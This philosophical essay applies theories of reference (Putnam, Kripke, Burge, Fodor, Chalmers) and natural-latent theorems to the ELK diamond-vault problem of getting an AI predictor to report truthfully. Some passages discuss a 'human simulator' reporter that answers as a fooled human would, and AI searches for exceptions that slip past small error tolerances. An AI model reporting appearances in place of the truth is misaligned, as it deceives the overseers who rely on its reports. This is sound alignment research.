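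David Lewis answered in 1984 that if two interpretations fit our use of a word equally well, the one that uses the more natural class is right. The members of a natural class resemble one another in ways that matter to how the world works. Electrons form a natural class, but a mixture of diamonds and teacups doesn't. Lewis claims that naturalness constrains reference whether or not we have a word for it. He isn't adding the sentence "words refer to natural classes" to the theory, where Putnam could reinterpret it.

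This deals with the dust, but it would be hard to use in a reporter. Lewis doesn't say how to calculate how natural a class is, or how much fit we should give up for more naturalness. Carbon crystals are presumably a more natural class than stones that satisfy a jeweller, but that doesn't show that the woman means only carbon crystals if everything she does with the word fits the jeweller's class at least as well.

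### A mathematical test for naturalness

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, propose conditions that we can check. They present their work as a response to W. V. O. Quine's point that two models can make the same predictions with very different internal structures. They don't discuss Lewis, but their conditions can serve a similar purpose to his naturalness.

Imagine that the woman and the predictor assign the same probabilities to two sets of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may use different latent variables to explain them. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural over $X_1$ and $X_2$ if it meets two conditions:

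- **Mediation:** once we know $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$. In symbols, $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out $\Lambda$ from either set of observations alone, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

For example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed states of two well-separated parts of a gas at equilibrium. You can estimate the temperature accurately from either part, and once you know it, the details of one part give almost no further information about those of the other. Temperature is therefore approximately natural. Likewise, what a stone is made of should be approximately natural over detailed measurements of its two halves. The number of dust grains in the vault isn't, because you can't work it out from either half of the stone.

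The main theorem says that any latent variable satisfying mediation determines every latent variable satisfying redundancy. The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Let $\Lambda$ satisfy mediation and let $\Lambda'$ satisfy redundancy, so that $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. Given $\Lambda$, the observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But both are $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself given $\Lambda$, which is possible only if it doesn't vary. So once we fix $\Lambda$, $\Lambda'$ can have only one value.

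So if the woman's variable is natural, we can compute it from whatever latent variable the predictor uses to explain how $X_1$ and $X_2$ are related. If the predictor's variable is natural too, the two are the same up to relabelling. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents are guaranteed to be computable in this way. The predictor could use $X_1$ itself as its latent variable, since $X_1$ trivially satisfies mediation. For this guarantee to hold, the woman's variable must then be a function of $X_1$, and by the same argument a function of $X_2$.

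The theorem also holds approximately. If mediation fails by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy by $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty that remains. (A fair coin toss has one bit.) Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does it again. The two batches usually give the same result, and redundancy fails by only about 0.058 bits. The bias therefore determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

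This requires the woman and the predictor to agree on the probabilities of the observations and on how to divide the observations into $X_1$ and $X_2$. Both of their latent variables must also satisfy mediation. There may also be no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined from either set of observations alone and the two sets are independent given that quantity.

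### The proof that failed and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell had earlier worked with a looser condition than redundancy. A "stochastic" natural latent can contain random noise, so the observations don't have to determine it. Each set of observations only has to provide all the information about the latent that the other set provides. The guarantee is also weaker. In the stochastic case, the short alternative proofs in *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* need an extra independence assumption about the two latents.

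If every stochastic natural latent came with a strict, "deterministic" one of similar quality, there would be less reason to worry about the strict condition. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed to prove this in 2025, with an error at most about nine times as large. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found a fatal flaw in the proof. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* recovered a version of the failed step by measuring the error differently, but this didn't restore the whole proof.

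In *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (August 2026), Lorell announced a new proof for two observables with finitely many values. He spent about a month producing it with large language models in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone who had independently formalized the conjecture confirmed that the proof also establishes their version. The proof shows that the total error of the deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one. By late August, commenters had reported reducing this factor to 698 and then 96, extending the result to any number of observables, and showing that the factor can't be below 1.948. Lorell's tests suggest that the true value is around 2.

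The size of the constant matters in practice. Suppose a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits. A constant of 1,771 guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 17.7 bits. If the two sets of observations share only one bit of information, this guarantee is worthless, because a latent that never changes already has an error of one bit. With a constant of 96, the bound is 0.96 bits, which is hardly better than that. With a constant of 2, the bound would be 0.02 bits, which would be useful.

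The failed proof didn't affect the translation theorems in *Natural Latents*, which assume the strict condition. The new result is about how often we can expect to find latents that satisfy that condition.

### Natural latents in the vault

The translation theorems are hardest to apply to the plan with the screen. If the two observations are the picture and what a hand would feel on the pedestal, the woman and the predictor both predict the picture, but she predicts that the hand would feel a stone and the predictor predicts that it wouldn't. Their predictions about the observations differ, so the theorems don't apply.

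They do agree about ordinary episodes, so we could try to find the translation there, but the theorem determines it only for predictor states that have some probability of occurring in those episodes. If a perfect screen never occurs in them, the theorem doesn't determine how to translate a state that contains one. "The stone is on the pedestal" and "the monitor shows a stone" would then be equally good translations, which again leaves us with both the direct translator and the human simulator.

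Including a few screens doesn't help much if we allow approximation. In the woman's model, the cases where the image appears contribute only about 0.00018 bits to her remaining uncertainty about the diamond. The theorem's error terms are averages, so even a tolerance of 0.001 bits could allow us to ignore everything that matters about the fake. A small average error is therefore not very reassuring if the AI is searching for exceptions.

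The result also depends on which observations we choose. If we use two cameras that the same screen can fool, they share the picture, so the natural latent is how the vault looks (the appearance reading). If we use the test results of two jewellers, it is something like whether the stone passes the ordinary tests (role). If we use measurements of the stone's two halves, it is the material (kind). If we use detailed scans of its flaws on two different days, it is roughly which stone this is (history). The two conditions therefore rule out the dust, but all four readings of "diamond" can pass them. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

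## What does "diamond" pick out if causes and kinds fix its reference?

Externalists would choose between the four readings of "diamond" by looking at how the woman's word became connected to the world outside her head. The connection might run through the stones people pointed at when they taught her the word, the way jewellers and other speakers use it, or whatever reliably causes her to think "diamond". These mechanisms mostly give the same result for the thief's screen but different results for look-alike stones.

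### Samples and the sameness relation

On Putnam's account, a teacher who points at some stones and calls them diamonds sets a standard, and the word then applies to anything of the same kind. Adapted from water to diamonds, his rule is

$$\forall W\;\forall x \in W:\quad x \text{ is a diamond} \iff x \;\,\mathrm{same}_K\; s_{@}.$$

Here $W$ is any possible world, $s_{@}$ stands for the samples in the actual world, and $\mathrm{same}_K$ is the relation of being the same kind of thing. Putnam rejects a version that replaces $s_{@}$ with the samples people point at in $W$, because he thinks a teacher who points at stones means those particular stones. On the rejected version, a stone of another substance would be a diamond in any world where people called such stones "diamonds".

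An ordinary test for diamonds is then a way of finding the standard rather than a definition. A stone can pass every test and still not be a diamond, if its underlying structure differs from that of the normal stones that pass. Putnam's example is a piece of metal that Archimedes couldn't have told from gold. Archimedes would have called it gold, and Putnam thinks he would have been wrong. Putnam adds that Archimedes might have come to agree, even without modern chemistry. If he had seen the metal separate into two others when it melted, he would have started to doubt that it was gold.

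For the vault, this gives the kind reading, so the answer is "no" for both the screen and the look-alike stone. Saul Kripke, who independently developed a similar theory, describes a case close to the faked camera in a passage that *Comments on Naming and Necessity* quotes. Someone uses an apparatus to produce a phenomenon in the sky that fools people into thinking they have seen lightning. Kripke denies that this would be lightning. *Comments* objects to his method of describing a strange situation, reporting what "we" would say about it and drawing a philosophical conclusion. The objection has some force for a look-alike stone, where people might disagree about what to say, but much less for fake lightning.

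The rule also needs a fallback for samples that turn out to have no common nature. "Jade" covers two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Putnam says that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. So if jewellers had always sold large quantities of two substances as "diamond", the reporter should say "yes" to either stone. If the samples shared only superficial characteristics, Putnam would apply the word to anything with those characteristics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other philosophers think a word for a kind would then apply to nothing, and that someone who used it would not express a thought.

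### One particular stone

A question about "the diamond" requires the reporter to track one particular stone. In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970, Kripke argues that speakers rarely pick out what a name refers to by describing it. Somebody names a thing, and other people learn the name from one another. Someone who learns the name this way can refer to the original thing even if much of what they believe about it is false. If the owner named her diamond Stella, a guard who has only heard the name can ask whether Stella is still in the vault, and the answer is no if a perfect copy has replaced it on the pedestal.

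Kripke also argues that a thing couldn't have had a different origin. Suppose someone made this table from one block of wood and could have made another table from a second block at the same time. They would have been two tables, and on Kripke's view two distinct things couldn't have been one thing. So a table made from the second block alone wouldn't have been this one, however similar it looked. By the same reasoning, a stone formed from other carbon couldn't have been Stella.

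This doesn't settle the slow robbery, in which somebody replaces the stone's atoms one by one. Kripke warns against confusing what a thing could originally have been made of with what changes it can survive, and the slow robbery is about survival. A causal chain can also lead back to the wrong object. The handout *Kripke's theory of reference* lists Gareth Evans's worry about babies mixed up shortly after birth, and a jeweller could mix up two stones in the same way.

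### The jewellers' usage

What the woman's word means may also depend on other people. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) describes a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, he gives up that belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

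Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history up to the moment he reports his fear, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to ailments outside the joints. Burge concludes that in this community the man has no beliefs about arthritis, because it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. The man's beliefs therefore differ between the two cases, even though his internal states are the same.

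We can build a similar pair of worlds for the vault. The woman thinks "diamond" covers any hard, clear gem, although every one she has handled was carbon. The stone on the pedestal is a white sapphire. In the first world, jewellers reserve "diamond" for the carbon stones, and in the second they apply it to white sapphires too. On Burge's view, the reporter should say "no" in the first world and "yes" in the second. The woman, the stone and her samples are the same in both, so the answers differ only because her community uses the word differently.

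Putnam also thinks speakers rely on one another. Most people want a gold ring to be gold and not just look it, but only some can tell, so he compares a word like "gold" to a steamship, which no one can operate alone. But his experts mainly detect what is already gold, while Burge's doctor corrects a mistake about how people use a word. The accounts could therefore conflict if jewellers began selling white sapphires as diamonds. Burge and Putnam also disagree about the slogan that meanings aren't in the head. According to *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge's view implies that meanings are in the head but that the outside world helps determine which meanings they are.

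Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal reply that Burge's patient never had the concept of arthritis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think that in both communities he has a different concept, which covers the ailment in his thigh. The encyclopedia notes that Burge partly agrees, since he says someone with an incomplete understanding also has another notion that roughly captures that understanding. If these critics are right, the woman's concept covers white sapphires, and the reporter should say "yes" in both worlds.

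Frances (2016), in *The Dual Concepts Objection to Content Externalism*, sets out a more elaborate argument for the critics' conclusion in order to reject it. Alf, a teenager, learns "arthritis" in the usual way and says "Uncle Bob had arthritis". In medical school he learns the definition but mistakenly decides that the word is ambiguous, like "bank". He now says, sincerely, both "Uncle Bob had arthritis" (in the sense he learned as a child) and "Uncle Bob didn't have arthritis" (in the sense he has just learned). The objection then has four steps:

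- Alf is confused but not irrational, so he must be using two concepts.
- The concept he uses as a medical student is the concept of arthritis.
- The concept he uses when he remembers his childhood is the one he had then.
- He therefore lacked the concept of arthritis as a teenager, and so does Burge's patient, who understands the word no better.

Frances points out that the conclusion would mean that perhaps hundreds of millions of competent English speakers have no beliefs about arthritis. The same puzzle arises for "gold", and for someone who doesn't realize that a pianist and a politician with the same name are the same person. He concludes that every theory of concepts faces the puzzle, including internalist ones, and traces it mainly to the many ways philosophers use the word "concept".

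McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, argues that the arthritis case shows much less than either side has claimed. Dierig says that most participants in the debate think the case relies on dubious intuitions, and he bases his own defense of externalism on Twin Earth instead. He uses Putnam's elms and beeches only to answer an obstinate internalist, who might say that each Oscar has beliefs about both water and twater because the same images and tests go with both concepts. By that reasoning, someone who can't tell the trees apart couldn't believe anything about elms without believing it about beeches too, which Dierig finds absurd. Likewise, a guard who knows "zircon" and "spinel" only as names of gems can still wonder whether the stone in the vault is a zircon without wondering whether it is a spinel.

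Which answer fits the woman depends largely on how she would take correction. If she would respond to "that's a sapphire, not a diamond" as the patient responds to his doctor, she is relying on the jewellers, and Burge's answer fits. If she would say that a sapphire is just what she meant, the critics' answer fits better. Although her readiness to accept correction is in her head, what the jewellers would tell her is not.

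### The disjunction problem

Causal theories of content try to explain what thoughts are about without using notions like meaning or reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* introduces them with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin called Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both, but it is of Judy because she helped to cause it. If the thief's screen replays old footage, the picture is of the original diamond for the same reason. The diamond's causal role can settle which stone the woman is thinking about, but her belief that it is still there is false.

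For general concepts, the simplest proposal is that "diamond" means whatever causes people to think "diamond". The reading notes *meaning and mental representation 24* (2007) summarize Jerry Fodor's theory, which starts from a strict version of this proposal. A symbol expresses a property if, by natural law, all and only instances of the property cause people to use the symbol. The "only" requirement fails when a thief puts up a convincing screen, because the screen also causes people to think "diamond".

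This leads to the disjunction problem, which Fodor made famous in 1984. Diamonds cause the woman's "diamond" thoughts, and so do screen images. If both causes count, the thought should mean "diamond or screen image", and she would be right even when the thief fools her. To explain her mistake, we need a reason to count diamonds but not screen images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that the problem also arises when no one is mistaken. Asking the woman which gem is the hardest would make her think "diamond" without giving her a false belief, but "diamond" doesn't mean that question.

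Fred Dretske proposed an information-based theory in 1981. In his strict sense, the picture carries the information that a diamond is present only if the picture, together with what the woman already knows, makes that certain. Such a signal could never mislead her, so to make room for error, Dretske suggested that a concept gets its content during a learning period, when teachers make sure that only the right things cause it. Fodor objected that the wrong things would also have caused it during that period if they had been present. If a teacher had shown the woman a good enough screen image, she would have said "diamond".

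Another proposal, which goes back to Dennis Stampe, says the thought refers only to what causes it under normal conditions. Tampering isn't normal, so the proposal rules out the thief's screen. But the picture on the monitor and the image on the woman's retina cause the thought under normal conditions, just as the diamond does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds Fodor's objections that the proposal doesn't explain why the word means "diamond" rather than "diamond under normal conditions", or why it keeps this meaning when conditions stop being normal.

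### Fodor's answer, tested on the vault

Fodor's own answer is that the wrong causes depend on the right one, but not the reverse. *meaning and mental representation 24* illustrates this with shrews that people mistake for mice. For the vault, we can compare two claims:

- If diamonds didn't cause "diamond" thoughts, screen images wouldn't either.
- If screen images didn't cause "diamond" thoughts, diamonds wouldn't either.

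The claim about diamonds is true, because a picture makes the woman think "diamond" only because diamonds look like that. The claim about screen images is false. If she learned to ignore screens, she would still recognize a diamond in her hand. Screens therefore depend on diamonds asymmetrically, and the word means "diamond". Applying the same test to other causes gives less welcome results:

| Other cause of the thought | If diamonds stopped causing it, would this stop too? | If this stopped causing it, would diamonds stop too? | What "diamond" means |
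|---|---|---|---|
| A screen image, for someone who has handled diamonds | Yes | No | Diamonds |
| A look-alike stone she can't tell from a diamond | Yes | Yes | Diamonds and look-alikes |
| The picture on a monitor, for someone who could only ever meet diamonds that way | No | Yes | The picture |

Any change in the woman that stopped her responding to either the diamond or the look-alike stone would stop her responding to both, so the asymmetry is missing and the theory gives the role reading. In the last row, a diamond can affect the person only through the picture, so the dependence runs the wrong way and the theory gives the appearance reading. This doesn't apply to the woman, because she has touched diamonds and seen them in shops, so she doesn't need any single picture or sensation to recognize one.

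A common objection to causal theories is that they assume what they are meant to explain. The obvious explanation for why the screen's power to cause the thought depends on the diamond's is that the woman takes the picture as a sign that a diamond is there. But this assumes that she can already think about diamonds, so Fodor needs the dependence to hold between natural laws without that explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attempts to separate the right causes from the wrong ones repeatedly risk presupposing meaning, and philosophers haven't agreed on one that works.

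*Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* raises a further difficulty with Fodor's assumptions about which properties of a thing cause a mentalese symbol. This matters in the vault case because a diamond's sparkle seems to cause the woman's thought more directly than its carbon does, and a look-alike can share the sparkle.

Farkas thinks that causal theories become more internalist when revised to solve such problems. In 1994 Fodor argued that content depends on laws rather than actual histories. If so, the woman from Earth and her twin share a concept, as internalists claim, because they respond in the same way to diamonds and look-alikes. Farkas notes that Fodor tried to avoid this kind of problem by claiming that the laws of nature don't allow XYZ to exist. It would be harder to claim this about diamond look-alikes, because they only have to fool the woman, not a chemist.

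### The same kind of what?

The stones the woman learned from were diamonds, but also gems, valuable objects and lumps of carbon. Something has to determine which of these kinds the teacher was pointing at. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke discusses Peter Geach's view that all pointing is ambiguous in this way. Someone who points at Nixon to name him has to convey that he means the man rather than the nose.

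In Putnam's rule, the problem is what $\mathrm{same}_K$ means:

| "Same kind" means | What else counts as a diamond | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Same element | The graphite in a pencil | A look-alike without carbon |
| Same element and crystal structure | A diamond grown in a laboratory | Graphite |
| Same structure and natural origin | A stone from another mine | A laboratory-grown diamond |
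| Same use and appearance as a gem | A look-alike that passes the ordinary tests | A dull industrial diamond |

If a thief swaps a mined diamond for a laboratory-grown one, then, accepting Putnam's rule isn't enough to tell the reporter what to say.

Putnam leaves part of this choice to speakers. Two liquids are the same if they share their important physical properties, and he says which properties are important depends on people's interests. Usually the important property is what something is made of, but someone using XYZ as water could call it "water". Whether silicon-based "tigers" on Mars would be tigers depends on the context.

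Barry Loewer and Georges Rey suggest that speakers name whatever they would distinguish as that kind of thing. Farkas thinks this is the right idea, but that history then plays no part in fixing reference. The woman wouldn't distinguish a look-alike from a diamond, so her concept should cover both. An externalist could reply that a natural kind word always picks out the most specific kind its samples belong to. Farkas objects that nobody could then have the concept of a duck, since every duck belongs to some more specific kind, like the ring-necked duck.

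The externalist's best remaining option is to say that the woman intends "diamond" to apply to whatever has the same underlying structure as her samples. Her intention then makes structure the relevant kind of sameness, and the stones determine which structure that is. If a twin had the same intention but different stones, her word would have a different extension. Farkas accepts this much but thinks it works only if speakers already have a fairly clear idea of molecular structure and regard it as decisive. Otherwise, nothing settles in advance which differences in structure would matter.

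Putnam would probably think this demands too much of speakers, because his Archimedes knows no chemistry but still reacts to how the metal melts. But the melting shows only that the metal differs from other gold in some respect, and a laboratory-grown diamond differs from a mined one too, in where it came from. To apply Putnam's rule, the reporter would still have to know which differences the woman cares about.

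### "Robber", "safe" and "in the room"

Most of what the woman wants to know about the vault isn't about natural kinds, but Putnam thinks his account covers the great majority of nouns. His test case is the pencil. He imagines us discovering that all pencils are living organisms. He thinks we could then say that pencils had turned out to be organisms, so "pencil" can refer to whatever has the nature of the local examples. He admits we might also say there had never been any pencils.

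The account doesn't cover words like "hunter", which just means someone who hunts. "Robber" seems similar, since we wouldn't look for a hidden structure that all robbers share. But Burge's argument can still apply to "robber", because he says it also covers words for social roles, artifacts and actions. The woman may call every thief a robber, while lawyers in her community reserve "robbery" for theft by force or threat. If somebody slips into the empty vault at night, the answer to "Was there a robber?" is "yes" on her own understanding and "no" by the lawyers' usage.

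"Safe" is harder for a causal theory. Whether the diamond is safe depends partly on what could happen to it later, and events that never happen can't cause the woman's thoughts now. "In the room" has no obvious hidden nature either, though it can be unclear whether something inside the wall counts. For these words, the samples add little to what she already understands. The right answers can differ between two worlds only if something in the vault differs, provided she is the same on the inside in both and the speakers around her use "safe" and "in the room" in the same way.

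## Can the contents of the head still give Putnam's verdict?

Putnam's verdict was that two people who are exactly alike inside can use one word for different things. What they share could still determine what each of them is talking about if it is a rule that gives different results in different surroundings. Everyone uses "I" by the same rule, for example, but each person refers to someone different. If the woman at the monitor and her twin share such a rule for "diamond", a reporter could give them different answers about the same stone even if nothing in their heads differs.

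### Fodor's function

Jerry Fodor thought psychology needed a kind of content that twins share. People's beliefs and desires explain what they do, and their surroundings can affect their actions only by affecting what is inside them. He therefore argued that the content that explains behavior should be the same for internal duplicates.

His early proposal was a description. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took the shared content of "water is wet" to be roughly that all the drinkable, transparent stuff that one can sail on is wet. Critics replied that if this content has nothing to do with truth or reference, it is hard to see why it counts as content. In 1987 Fodor proposed a function instead:

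$$\text{narrow content}:\ \text{context} \longmapsto \text{wide content}.$$

The function maps the context of someone who learned "diamond" from carbon stones to a thought about carbon stones, and her twin's context to a thought about the other substance, which I'll call the twin substance. The context has to include where she acquired the concept as well as where she is now, because a weekend on the twin planet wouldn't change what she means.

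Fodor noticed two difficulties. Nobody can say what the shared content is, because the English words we would use have wide content. The shared content is also neither true nor false until we add a context. If the vault holds a stone of the twin substance, "there is a diamond in the vault" is false when the woman thinks it and true when her twin does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the proposal gives no procedure for finding a given thought's function. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich objects that Fodor's narrow content sorts mental states too coarsely and too erratically for a serious scientific psychology. By 1994 Fodor had given up the idea that psychology needs narrow content.

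A reporter has different needs from a psychologist. It can supply a context, so it matters little that the function has no truth value without one. The lack of a procedure is a much bigger problem, because somebody has to extract the function from the woman's head.

### Two intensions for one word

Two-dimensional semantics offers a more detailed account of the shared rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* credits the version that matters here to Chalmers and Frank Jackson. In the technical sense they use, an intension is a function that gives a word's extension in every possible world. Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, argues that a concept has two of them:

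- The **epistemic intension** gives what the word applies to in a world if that world turns out to be the one we live in.
- The **subjunctive intension** gives what the word applies to in a world that might have existed, given what our own world is actually like.

Ordinary conditionals show the difference. If we discover that the stones people have always called "diamonds" are made of the twin substance, we should conclude that diamonds are made of it. But suppose the stones are in fact carbon. On Putnam's view, if jewellers had always sold the twin substance, they would have been selling something other than diamonds.

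The table below applies this to "There is a diamond in the vault". In the carbon world, people learned the word "diamond" from carbon stones, and the vault contains one. The twin-substance world is the same except that all these stones are made of the twin substance. Each row takes one world as actual, and each column is a world that we describe from the actual world.

| | Describing the carbon world | Describing the twin-substance world |
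|---|---|---|
| **The carbon world is actual** | "Diamond" applies to carbon stones, and the vault has one. True | "Diamond" still applies to carbon stones, and the vault has none. False |
| **The twin-substance world is actual** | "Diamond" applies to twin-substance stones, and the vault has none. False | "Diamond" applies to twin-substance stones, and the vault has one. True |

Each row is the sentence's subjunctive intension if that row's world is actual. The epistemic intension is the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the world we describe is also the one we take to be actual. The woman and her twin share the whole table, but the woman lives in the top row's world and her twin in the bottom row's.

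Chalmers argues that duplicates' thoughts must share an epistemic intension. Suppose Oscar and Twin Oscar each think "there is water in my pool". If either accepts that XYZ has always filled the lakes around him and also fills his pool, he should conclude that his thought is true. If he accepts that XYZ fills the lakes but his pool contains H2O, he should conclude that it is false. They reason alike from the same suppositions, so their thoughts are true in the same scenarios. Chalmers says the same of a brain in a vat that matches Oscar's.

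The rule can also refer to how other people use a word. For Burge's patient, "arthritis" applies roughly to whatever the people around him call "arthritis". He and his twin share this rule, although their doctors use the word for different diseases. The rule can include a causal history too. In Chalmers's example, the name "Gödel" may pick out whoever stands in the right causal relation to the person using it. Similarly, a guard's rule for "Stella" could be "the stone that the owner gave this name", which a perfect copy of the stone wouldn't satisfy.

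Chalmers therefore calls Putnam's conclusion "only half-true". What is in the head determines the extension given what he calls a centered world, which is a world with a particular person and time marked in it, but not given an objective description of the universe, since that description might include both planets. He also doubts whether Kripke and Putnam are right about the two cells off the diagonal, though he goes along with them. This doubt mostly doesn't matter for a reporter, because the woman is asking about the world she actually lives in.

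### The rule as instructions

Read as instructions, the account tells the reporter to take the rule from the woman, take the facts from the predictor, and compute the answer. If her rule works as Putnam thinks, the answers are:

| Stones from which the asker learned "diamond" | What is in the vault | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | A carbon stone | Yes |
| Carbon | A twin-substance stone | No |
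| Twin substance | A twin-substance stone | Yes |
| Twin substance | A carbon stone | No |
| Either | Only a screen that a thief put up today | No |

These answers match those of the kind reading for the two women, but here they all come from one rule that both women have in their heads.

The predictor may be uncertain, so the reporter has to average over its descriptions of the world. Let $f(z)$ be 1 if the woman's rule gives "yes" for the description $z$, and 0 otherwise. Then

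$$P(\text{yes}) = \sum_z f(z)\,P(z \mid \text{before}, \text{action}).$$

Suppose the predictor assigns a 95% probability to her having learned the word from carbon stones and 5% to her having learned it from the twin substance. Independently of that, it assigns a 10% probability to the stone in the vault being carbon and 90% to its being the twin substance. The probability of "yes" is then $0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.14$, whereas a reporter that only checked the vault for carbon would answer 0.10. The predictor's descriptions therefore have to cover the stones she learned from as well as the one in the vault, and a model that only forecasts camera footage may have little reason to represent the stones she learned from.

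The reporter also has to apply the rule from the point of view of the right person at the right time. A plan might replace the diamond with a screen and then get everyone to call screens "diamonds". If the reporter applied the rule from the woman's point of view next year, it might say that the vault will contain a diamond. But she is asking today, with the word as she uses it now, so the answer should be "no".

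### Translation through reality

These instructions have the same shape as the translation through reality that Christiano and colleagues sketch in their footnote:

$$\text{predictor's net} \longrightarrow \text{reality} \longrightarrow \text{human's net}.$$

The epistemic intension is a candidate for the arrow from reality to the human's net, the details of which were left open. It takes a complete description of how things are, centered on the woman, and gives the value her "diamond" variable should have.

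However, the footnote explains the arrow differently, as some "real" correspondence between each net and reality that causes the net's predictions to be good. Good predictions are compatible with both the kind reading and the role reading. If the woman's model predicts how diamonds behave under a jeweller's tests, it does so equally well whether "diamond" corresponds to carbon stones (the kind reading) or to anything that passes the tests (the role reading). Newman's objection, that too many things fit a structure, is a more extreme version of this problem. Unlike the footnote, Chalmers also considers what the woman would conclude if she learned which stones were which.

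His account doesn't explain how the predictor's net relates to reality. The woman's rule needs a description of the world, but the predictor provides only the states of its own nodes. In ARC's example, each node records what is at one point in space, so the example already specifies what the nodes represent. A trained network would come without those labels. We would then need an account of what its states refer to, and the rule can't provide one.

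Christiano and colleagues think a better philosophical understanding of the relationship could be one approach to ELK, but they aren't sure it's necessary. They look for cases in which a training strategy clearly fails, and they can find these where the right translation is obvious. If someone solved those cases, they say, they could move on to ones where it isn't clear what the reporter should do. The case of the two women with stones of the same substance would be a good one to start with.

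### Does she have such a rule?

The woman may not have a rule that covers these worlds. Ned Block raised a version of this worry against Fodor. To find the value of Fodor's function in another context, we have to imagine the same thought there, and it isn't clear what makes it the same. If we keep only the mental symbol fixed, there are contexts where the "water" symbol means steel. If we keep the extension fixed, the function gives H2O everywhere. If we keep the narrow content fixed, we are assuming what we wanted to explain. Robert Stalnaker adds that this kind of narrow content depends on wide content, since we have to know what the thought would be about in each context before we can fill in the function.

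Chalmers replies that his intensions don't require anyone in the other world to have the thought. We take the woman's own thought and ask what she should conclude if she accepted that the other world was hers. I think this answers Block, but it requires that there be something she should conclude. Alex Byrne and James Pryor doubt that people know enough about the kinds they talk about to identify them. Chalmers answers that people need only be able to identify a kind once they have enough information. He accepts that for vague words even complete information may not settle the matter, and the intension then has no definite value.

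Her rule could also differ from the one Putnam needs. If it covers both substances, as Farkas would say, all four cells of the two-dimensional table are "true", and it no longer matters which world is actual. Gabriel Segal, who thinks that all content is narrow, calls the attempt to combine narrow and wide content an "unworkable compromise" and rejects the intuition about Twin Earth. Two-dimensional semantics doesn't refute either of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2010) calls it "just a formal tool", and what goes in the cells has to come from the woman's own judgments.

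Even if she has a rule, extracting it may be very hard. Chalmers considers whether someone could explain epistemic content in naturalistic terms, perhaps by idealizing a person's dispositions to reason, and says that "no such explanation is currently available". One obstacle he mentions is that the idealization is normative. It concerns what she ought to conclude, but a brain scan or a record of her answers shows only what she does conclude.

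The obvious method is to ask her, or to predict what she would say. Christiano and colleagues suggest something close to this. They think a model understands a question if it can predict people's answers to more or less any hypothetical question that would clarify the words. Unlike the human simulator, a reporter built this way would predict what she would conclude if someone told her what had really happened.

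She couldn't take in everything that had really happened. Chalmers imagines a thinker with a supercomputer that stores the facts and does the reasoning, and points out that a partial description is often enough. That seems right for the screen. As Christiano and colleagues say, people may be unable to follow the events of a robbery but can still easily understand that the diamond isn't in the room. But it is hard to choose the partial description. If it mentions the stone's hardness and sparkle but omits what the stone is made of, she might say "yes" and then change her mind on hearing the rest. To rule this out, we would have to know that no omitted fact would change her answer, and the only system with all the facts is the one we are trying to check.

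Another objection is that the rule may itself contain words with wide content. Ernest Lepore and Barry Loewer raised this against descriptions like "the clear, drinkable liquid around here". On some other Twin Earth, what people call "liquid" might be masses of fine sand that look and behave like liquids, so "liquid" would differ in extension between twins too. The same argument applies to "stone". Replacing each such word with a further description helps only if we eventually reach words without wide content.

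Chalmers replies that such a description is only a rough guide to the rule. The rule is the function from scenarios to extensions, and we can specify it by giving its values without summarizing it in words. But we still have to describe the scenarios. If we tell the woman that the stone in the vault is carbon, we have used a natural kind word that her twin might apply to something else. Chalmers therefore requires descriptions in neutral terms, which mean the same for twins wherever they live. Sarah Sawyer argues that no such terms are available. Chalmers thinks a qualitative description will do if it includes enough information. For the diamond, it might say that the stone in the vault differs in internal arrangement from every stone the woman learned the word from. This avoids "carbon", though we would also need to check whether "internal arrangement" and "stone" are neutral.

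### What the two sides still disagree about

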